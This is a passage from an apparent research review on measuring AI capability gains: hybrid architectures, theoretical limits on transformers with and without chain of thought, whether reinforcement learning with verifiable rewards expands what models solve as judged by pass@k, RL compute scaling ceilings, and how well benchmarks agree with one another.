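*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a hybrid with Olmo 3, a largely similar transformer, in a controlled test at 7 billion parameters. The hybrid uses fixed-state layers in place of the Olmo 3 attention layers that can access only a window of recent tokens. It scored higher on standard evaluations, but it kept the attention layers that can access the whole input, so the result is only weak evidence about models without those layers.

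A hybrid's recall can be fragile because it depends on so few layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that long-range recall relies disproportionately on the attention layers and that fine-tuning on chains of thought can break it. *Canon Layers at Scale* (2026), a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, reports that none of the hybrids it tested could reliably answer questions that required combining two facts. It cites unreliable retrieval in linear layers as one reason to keep attention, at least until a linear model can match a transformer of the same size on inputs of about 4,000 tokens.

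### Two multipliers for one pair of models

The figures in *Zoology* are detailed enough to calculate the gain of attention over Hyena in two ways. Both calculations compare the 125-million-parameter attention model with the 158-million-parameter Hyena model, which is the baseline. Both models trained on 10 billion tokens, so operations per input can stand in for training compute, which was almost the same for the two.

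The attention model has an overall perplexity of 11.01 and used 2.46 trillion operations per input. A straight line between the two Hyena models in the table, with loss plotted against the logarithm of compute, reaches that perplexity at about 3.2 trillion operations. Measured by overall perplexity, attention's compute gain over Hyena is therefore 1.3x.

To match the attention model on recall tokens, Hyena has to reach a perplexity of 2.16. Extending the same kind of line well beyond the two models gives a gain of about 10x. That estimate appears too low, because the 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model still had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens. Judging by its size and larger training set, it used at least 35 times as much compute as the attention model.

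| Tokens used for the comparison | Gain of attention over Hyena |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 1.3x |
| Recall tokens | more than 35x |
| Other tokens | 0.9x |

The 1.3x and 0.9x figures come from only two Hyena models, so small errors in either model's results would change them, but no plausible error of that kind would bring them near 35x. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) instead fits curves over several model sizes for a transformer and six hybrids, with one scaling law for ordinary loss and another for perplexity on long inputs.

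The figure for recall also assumes ordinary training. Lindqvist and Orvieto's changes greatly improved recall in linear attention models with the same amount of training text and number of updates. If similar changes worked for Hyena, it would need far less compute to match attention on recall, and the gain could fall well below 35x.

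## What chain of thought lets a fixed network compute

A transformer can look up any part of its input, but it has only a fixed number of layers to process what it finds. Some problems take many steps that each depend on the previous result, and longer inputs need more steps. With chain of thought, a model can take the steps one at a time and write down each result. Theorems about this difference are the strongest theoretical case for a gain that no amount of training compute could match.

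### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects start in the order ABCDE and are rearranged by a list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, swapping 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping 1 and 4 gives DCABE. The task is to name the final order for a list of any length.

A transformer with chain of thought can write the new order after every swap. Each step needs only the previous order and the next swap, so the same few layers are enough every time. Writing each order takes at least one more pass through the network, so a list of 1,000 swaps gets at least 1,000 passes.

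A transformer that answers immediately makes one forward pass. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer list of swaps adds parallel work but no layers. Within that pass, only layers 11 and above can use a result from layer 10, so a calculation in a 32-layer model can run through at most 32 layers in succession, however long the list is. When the model writes a result as a token and reads it back, the result enters at the first layer, and the whole network can build on it.

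A single pass can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, rather than take the swaps one by one. Each round halves the number of items, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds. The number of layers still has to grow, but only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Some tasks have a shortcut that needs the same number of layers however long the input is. To add a list of numbers modulo 7, for example, a model can count how often each number occurs and ignore the order. Order matters when tracking objects through a series of swaps, and nobody knows such a shortcut for five or more objects.

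### TC0, P and the number of written steps

Computer scientists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Adding and multiplying numbers are in TC0.

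P is the class of problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. It contains everything in TC0.

The main results for a transformer with a fixed number of layers, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey them in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, depend on how many steps it may write for an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
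|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ steps on an ordinary computer |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a yes-or-no question that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer while reading the input once. Questions about the order of five objects after a series of swaps qualify, because five objects have only 120 possible orders.

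The limits in the first two rows assume that the numbers inside the network have about $\log n$ bits for $n$ tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove the abilities in the last two rows in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They assume idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best matches, and a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation. In their proof, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Attention then finds what the machine last wrote at its current position.

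Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach similar conclusions more simply in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They turn the problem into a circuit and have the network write the value of one gate per token. To compute each gate's value, the network looks up the values of the gate's two inputs and combines them. Their construction works even when the network's numbers have a constant number of bits, though it allows different weights for each input length.

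A chain of only $\log n$ steps adds little because so few different chains of that length are possible. Ten binary tokens, for example, can form 1,024 chains. A wide enough circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one whose every token matches what the model would have generated.

Some problems require long chains of thought. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites proofs that, under an idealised form of attention, a model needs a number of written steps at least proportional to the input length to multiply numbers, find a median or compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s).

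### Which separations are proved

A fixed-depth transformer without a chain of thought provably stays within TC0, but the claim that tracking swaps lies outside TC0 rests on a conjecture. Tracking swaps among five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. It is therefore outside TC0 only if TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody has proved. Similarly, evaluating an arbitrary circuit is outside TC0 only if TC0 and P differ, which Kolaitis and Sengupta note is also an open question. If TC0 and P were equal, a wide enough transformer of fixed depth could solve every problem in P without a chain of thought.

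Some separations need no conjecture, but they matter less in practice. Li and colleagues prove that if the numbers in a transformer have a constant number of bits, it can't even decide parity on long inputs without a chain of thought, but can with one. This limit disappears if the number of bits grows slowly with input length. The 16-bit models in their experiments learned sums of this kind at the lengths tested.

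Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit of this sort for transformers with several layers. The task is to apply $L$ functions in sequence, and it is exponentially harder for a model with $L$ layers than for one with $L+1$ or one with a chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes the exact condition, for $H$ attention heads of dimension $d$ and numbers of $p$ bits:

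$$H \times d \times p \leq n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For a small two-layer model with 8 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 8,192, so the theorem applies only to inputs longer than about $10^{1000}$ tokens.

### Training with and without a chain

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four problems: adding numbers modulo 2 or 7, combining rearrangements of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, and evaluating a circuit. Modular addition has a fixed-depth shortcut, but the other three probably don't.

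The experiments compared three kinds of training. The first group of models learned to predict only the final answers. The second also learned to predict the intermediate results but couldn't use them as input. The third learned to write the intermediate results as a chain and could use them as input for later steps. The second group is an important control because a chain provides extra training signal as well as extra depth, and this group gets only the extra signal.

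On the rearrangements, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five objects, while models with a chain solved the task. For repeated squaring, a single layer was enough with a chain. On the sums, shallow models without a chain did well at moderate lengths, as the theory predicts, though a chain still helped with long lists.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps a model can track in a single pass on a related task with 60 possible outcomes. Models that could not read back their intermediate results tracked about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even when the lists were longer. Four-layer models with a chain of thought were right every time at lengths up to 128. When the experimenters replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected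 by chance. Filler also gives a model more tokens to process, so inference compute alone doesn't explain the benefit.

The paper also proves that erasing the chain of thought returns any transformer to the limit of a single pass, regardless of its training. It gives that limit as chance level for this task, but this can be true only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

### Adding layers instead of written steps

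All these limits hold the number of layers fixed while the input grows, whereas developers usually add layers when they scale up a model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every regular language. With $d$ layers, a transformer can handle inputs of up to $2^{(d-9)/4} + 1$ symbols. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 54 symbols and 80 layers for about 220,000. (The paper's introduction gives figures twice as large.)

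Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network. With 80 layers, the construction covers a billion points, but only if the input includes about $10^{27}$ blank tokens as workspace.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on the task with 60 outcomes. They recorded the greatest number of steps each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took 4.8 more layers, and the fitted line gives about 310 steps for 24 layers. Increasing width helped far less, with each doubling adding only about seven steps in six-layer models. At that rate, reaching 310 steps would take a width of several hundred trillion, while the experiment went up to 1,024. The exact numbers depend on the training, since He and colleagues' eight-layer models tracked 110 steps where this line gives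 about 31.

Ordinary scaling adds serial depth slowly. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper bounds on the number of operations that must run in sequence between one token and the next. The bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, only 2.6 times as high. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) also find that depth has grown slowly among open-weight models in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

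Even slow growth in depth lets a model track much longer lists of swaps. If training text increases in proportion to parameters, a 27-fold larger model takes about 730 times the compute. If that model is 2.6 times deeper than a 24-layer original, the fitted line predicts that it could track lists about 250 times as long. A chain of thought's advantage on lists of that length would then be worth roughly 730 times the compute, which is large but finite. The figure is rough because it extends the line far beyond 24 layers.

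Other problems need much more depth. Cryptographers conjecture that squaring a number $n$ times modulo a suitable large number takes about $n$ sequential steps, even with a vast number of parallel processors. If each layer could do one squaring, 8,000 squarings would take 8,000 layers. Going from 80 layers to 8,000 at constant width would multiply the parameters by 100 and, at 20 training tokens per parameter, the training compute by 10,000, assuming so deep a network could be trained at all. If width grew with depth as it does in Gemma 3, training compute would grow by a factor of more than ten trillion. A model with a chain of thought could instead write out the 8,000 results one after another.

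So a chain's compute-equivalent gain can grow without limit in both cases. At constant width, it grows with the square of the number of squarings, but for swaps it grows only with the square of the logarithm of their number.

### Solutions that training doesn't find

A theorem about what a network can express shows only that suitable weights exist. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers seem to need written steps in practice even for many problems inside TC0, including parity and multiplication. One of He and colleagues' tasks has a fixed-depth shortcut that would give perfect accuracy, but their models without a chain of thought never learned it and scored about 25% on lists of 128. A baseline can therefore level off on a task even though no theorem rules out a solution.

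Training can also fail to teach a model to use a chain well. He and colleagues tried shorter chains that recorded only some of the intermediate results, and accuracy stayed at chance with all of them. A four-layer model can track about 30 steps in one pass, so in principle it should have coped with a chain that skipped every second result.

Large general-purpose models have similar trouble. In tests, He and colleagues described the task with 60 outcomes in words and gave it to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. Using its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time on lists of 4 steps and 29% of the time on lists of 8. No model exceeded 7.5% on longer lists. In theory, a tiny transformer with a chain of thought can solve the task for lists of any length.

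### When "no amount of training compute" is justified

The phrase is accurate for a model that answers without a chain of thought and has a fixed number of layers, when the task is outside TC0 and its inputs can be arbitrarily long. If the relevant conjectures hold, such tasks include tracking five objects, finding routes through a network and evaluating circuits. More data or longer training would not let the model handle every input length, and its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

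Once scaling can add layers, the claim becomes weaker. Each model still fails on long enough inputs, but for any given length, some model succeeds. Even without more layers, a large enough network could in principle store the answer to every input of a given length, although a table for all lists of 20 swaps would need $10^{20}$ entries (five positions allow ten different swaps). Benchmarks limit input length, so these theorems alone can't establish an infinite gain on one.

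Without chain of thought, a network would need far more layers than is practical for tasks with thousands of dependent steps and no known parallel shortcut, such as repeated squaring or working out what a long program will do. But trained models with about a dozen layers can handle a list of 50 swaps.

No theorem settles this for mathematics exams, because nobody knows how many dependent steps their questions require. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of four open-weight reasoning models with filler, accuracy on 500 questions from MATH fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The remaining accuracy ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model. Larger models solved more problems in a single pass, but the loss was roughly constant across sizes, so about as many problems still needed a chain. The test may understate what a single pass can do, because developers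 had trained these models to think before answering.

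## Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

A chain of thought helps only if the model writes useful steps, and pre-training on ordinary text does not reliably teach it to. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, has raised reasoning scores a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

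### Rewarding answers that pass a check

One round of RLVR has four steps:

1. Give the model a problem and sample several answers, each with its own chain of thought.
2. Check each answer with a program, which compares the result with the known solution or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. Compare each reward with the average reward for that problem.
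4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

GRPO, the algorithm that most of these experiments use, calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

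If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardest problems therefore provide no signal. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 98% of the time. Problems that the model always solves provide no signal either, so it learns mainly from those it solves some of the time.

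The method is also better suited to subjects with easy, objective checks, such as mathematics and programming, since no program can reliably grade a short story or a legal argument.

### One attempt and many attempts

To separate new abilities from better reliability, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

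$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

If a model solves each problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@100 is about 63% and its pass@500 about 99%. Suppose training raises the success rate to 50%. The model's single-attempt score is 50 times higher, but its pass@500 rises only from about 99% to almost 100%. In that case training has improved sampling efficiency, because the model needs fewer attempts to solve the same problems.

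Training can even raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. On a benchmark of two problems, the base model (the model before RLVR) might solve the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. If the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about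 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models already have all the reasoning found in the trained models. Part of their evidence is that a base model assigned low perplexity to its trained version's answers, meaning it was quite likely to write them itself. They ran that check on only two competition problems, which is weak support for such a broad claim. Their pass@k results are much stronger evidence.

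Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model fine-tuned on chains of thought from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept solving many more problems than its base model as both were given more attempts. Further training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, at least when the examples come from a better model.

The problems that a model can no longer solve after RLVR are often ones that the base model could barely solve, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces the loss to the opening steps of a solution. In a number puzzle, the trained model rarely began alternative solutions but could still complete them. Changes aimed at those opening steps restored up to 38% of the range of solutions without lowering pass@1.

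Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also found that a model can keep most of the accuracy gained in training without losing as much variety. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% on its own. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

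### Problems that become solvable

Several groups report that trained models can solve problems their base models cannot. ProRL trained a small model for unusually long on many kinds of reasoning task. Several of the same researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which later compared the trained model with its starting model question by question. Cai and colleagues added a little help from a stronger model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on single steps and tested them on problems with several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool.

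| Study | Models | Tasks | Largest k | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5 (7B to 32B) and Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, code, visual mathematics | 1,024 | Base models ahead at large k |
| Wu and colleagues | ProRL (1.5B) and others up to 14B | Mathematics, puzzles, science, facts, code | 16,384 | ProRL's second version gained 48 questions and lost 175 |
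| Cai and colleagues | Five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models (7B to 8B) | Three mathematics benchmarks | 256 | Average pass@256 up 9.8 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Invented algebra with 2 to 5 steps | 128 | Some problems went from no successes to regular ones |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Questions that need two linked searches | 64 | Solved 81 of 100 questions, up from 77 |

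ProRL's net loss combines very different results on different tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the starting model's 40% with 1,024. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so these comparisons measure what RLVR adds to a model that can already reason at length.

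Gains can also disappear during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, even on a benchmark outside the training data, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Results also depend on the benchmark. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose from 94.5% to 96.9% on school mathematics. On a wider set of mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues found that an OLMo 2 model of the same size became able to solve 83 new questions but could no longer solve 104 others.

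The improvement that Cai and colleagues report depends on help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the original model's ability, fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen examples can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

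### Many steps that each become more reliable

Wang and colleagues suggest how more reliable steps could produce a new ability. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, of the time. Raising each step to 70% raises the overall rate to about 17%. In their experiments, the success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

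They treat the five-step problem as impossible for the original model because all 128 attempts could easily fail. But by the pass@k formula, the model has about a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Since the original model would probably solve the problem given enough attempts, this "new" ability is the same kind of efficiency gain that Yue and colleagues describe.

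The distinction matters less on longer problems. With 20 steps, the trained model would succeed about once in 1,250 attempts and the original model about once in 29 billion. One attempt by the trained model is then equivalent to about 23 million by the original, compared with 69 on a five-step problem. Because the multiplier changes with the number of steps, even a gain that consists entirely of greater reliability has no single multiplier.

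This calculation assumes that the model can already combine the steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning extended this ability to chains of three to five parts only after fine-tuning on two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had mastered the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills rarely combined them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

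Training on combinations of problems works better than training on the problems separately. In *Composition-RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems scored 74% on three-part ones, compared with 46% for a model trained only on the original problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger versions and use solution structures absent from their training. Neither result shows whether the base model could have solved these problems given thousands of attempts.

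### Agents that search in several rounds

Retrying is a poor substitute for reasoning when a task requires information from outside the model. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't use the first result to choose the second search, however many times it retries. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure pass@(k, T), where $T$ is the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each attempt.

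Both models were allowed 64 attempts of up to five rounds each. On questions with linked searches, the trained model solved five that the untrained model didn't, and missed one that the untrained model solved. If training had no overall effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Both models had the same number of rounds, so the benefit of searching more deeply can't by itself explain the difference. On mathematics without tools, the model solved 84 out of 100 problems both before and after training.

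The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the linked questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning missed one of those but solved nine others. Learning from its own attempts seems to have helped, but 64 attempts are too few to show that the base model could never solve the newly solved questions.

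### Lucky guesses and millions of attempts

With many attempts, a model may reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1,024 of about 64% and a pass@8,192 above 99.9%. A base model whose answers vary more also guesses a wider range of numbers. Wu and colleagues found that with 8,192 attempts, ProRL's starting model scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, while ProRL's first version scored 83.3%. Lucky guesses could explain this difference of three problems out of 30.

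Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the chains of thought for the hardest problems. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one answer with correct reasoning. The same was true of five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is also a poor explanation for their programming results, because code has to pass several tests. Their main finding therefore doesn't seem to be due to guessing, at least at a few hundred attempts.

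When a model finds no correct answer, the result sets only an upper bound on its success rate. No successes in 256 attempts is consistent with a rate of up to about 1.2%, and no successes in 16,384 with up to about 0.02%. A language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so with unrestricted sampling even a very weak model would eventually write any finite solution. As $k$ grows without limit, pass@k approaches 100% for every model and cannot distinguish between them.

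When $k$ is in the millions, the comparison is with brute-force search. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes 5,000 tokens per answer would need about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations to make a million attempts at each of 500 problems, which is six times the compute needed to train the model on 20 tokens per parameter. Someone would also need a reliable way to find the correct answer among a million candidates. A few thousand attempts can be a useful baseline for code with thorough tests or for formal proofs. For an ordinary question with no automatic check, the single-attempt score is usually more relevant.

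### Ceilings and efficiency

How far RLVR can improve the single-attempt score is a separate question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted a sigmoid to the share of correct answers on held-out problems:

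$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, and $R_C$ is the score after reinforcement learning with compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has achieved half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve gave a ceiling of 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same early data gave 1.0, far above the level at which the run was flattening out. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

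Some recipes improved faster at first but levelled off lower. Limiting answers to about 14,000 tokens gave quicker early progress than allowing 32,000, but the longer limit led to a higher ceiling. Small batches of problems also did better early on but fell behind later. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe. Removing it from the finished recipe for the same model made little difference, so a component's effect on the ceiling depends on the other components.

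The formula shows which improvements a compute multiplier can describe. If a new recipe changes only $C_{\text{mid}}$, it reaches every score with the same fraction of the old compute, and the old $C_{\text{mid}}$ divided by the new one is an exact multiplier. If $B$ changes, the multiplier depends on scale. If $A$ rises, no multiplier applies to scores at or above the old ceiling, because the old recipe cannot reach them with any amount of compute.

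For example, two recipes might both start at 0.30 with $B = 1$. The old one has a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.52, and the new one has a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.61.

| Target score | GPU-hours, old recipe | GPU-hours, new recipe | Gain of the new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 830 | 1,430 | 0.6x |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 5,450 | 1.8x |
| 0.51 | 21,000 | 6,300 | 3.3x |
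| 0.55 | never | 12,500 | none |

A developer who tested both recipes for 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the old one.

These ceilings apply to one starting model and one set of training problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The ceilings also describe average accuracy on one attempt, so they don't limit what a model could solve with many attempts.

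Reinforcement learning also accounts for a growing share of training compute. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Leaving this compute out of an effective-compute calculation may have caused little error for early reasoning models, but it will overstate the gain for later ones.

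### Better answers or longer ones

Part of the gain in a single attempt comes from the model writing more. In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated how much, using Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its base model. He plotted the newer model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points lay close to a straight line. He used the line to estimate what the newer model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. He attributed the improvement over the older model at that length to better answers, and the rest of the gain to longer ones.

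| Benchmark | Better answers at equal length | Longer answers | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI estimated that length accounts for a smaller share, about half. This is partly because Epoch AI, unlike Ord, did not count the extra text that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes even with extended thinking off.

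His estimate rests on one pair of models, and a straight line can't continue up to a perfect score. He reports that length still accounted for the larger share with S-shaped curves. But the two parts are not independent causes. An older model told to write more might ramble, and reinforcement learning taught the newer model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long.

Effective compute does not include the compute used to produce each answer. By that measure, the training method would account for the full 34-point improvement on MATH, but it would account for only six points if answers of equal length were compared.

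One commenter agreed that reinforcement learning mostly works by making longer answers useful, but rejected Ord's premise that progress from larger pre-training runs had stalled. The commenter thought GPT-4.5 used closer to 10 times than 100 times the compute of GPT-4, so its modest improvement was unsurprising. The commenter also considered the growth of reinforcement learning mostly a one-time boost and expected larger pre-training runs to contribute more.

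### A larger pre-trained model as the baseline

Nearly all of these experiments compare a trained model with its own starting point, but effective compute depends on how much more pre-training a base model would need to match the trained model. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. If a 7-billion-parameter model learns to solve a problem it had failed 16,384 times, a 70-billion-parameter base model might solve the same problem on its first attempt, and the compute-equivalent gain would be finite. Or a base model might solve every problem within 256 attempts, while no larger base model matched the trained model's accuracy on one attempt. The compute-equivalent gain in pass@1 would then be unbounded, even though training had not made any new problems solvable.

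There is very little direct evidence on the second comparison. Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning models rely on curves extended beyond the available base models. Yue and colleagues tested base models of several sizes, but their argument compares each with its own trained version. The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough calculation, because they include Qwen3 base models of two sizes:

| Benchmark | 4B base model | 8B base model | 4B model after RLVR |
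|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 20.4% | 23.0% |

If both base models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one used about twice the compute. Assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, RLVR improved scores as much as increasing compute about 6.6x on MATH-500 and 2.4x on AIME. Each estimate extends a line through only two base models, and the AIME figures come from 60 problems, so the difference between the two gains may not be real.

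The calculation also covers only single attempts. To find out whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that pre-training alone cannot, researchers would have to test much larger base models on the problems that the trained model solves but the small base model fails at every tested $k$. None of these studies reports such a test.

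## How much of model performance one dimension explains

The techniques described so far help some skills much more than others, yet released models tend to be good or bad at many things together. A model that beats its rivals at competition mathematics usually beats them at programming and science questions too. If one underlying ability drives all these scores, a single number might describe a whole model well, even though few of the techniques used to build it multiply effective compute by the same factor for every skill.

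### Agreement between benchmarks

Epoch AI measured this agreement with rank correlations, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts the ranking on a coding test almost as well as another coding test does.

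Epoch AI kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark, which left 15 or 17 (its page gives both numbers). With only five models in common, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The median correlation is more reliable than any single one because it covers more than 100 pairs of benchmarks.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.68 rank about one pair of models in four in opposite orders. At a correlation of 0.79, this happens for about one pair in five. With a common multiplier, only noise would cause these reversals, and it probably does explain some of them, especially between models of similar ability.

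### The statistical model behind the index

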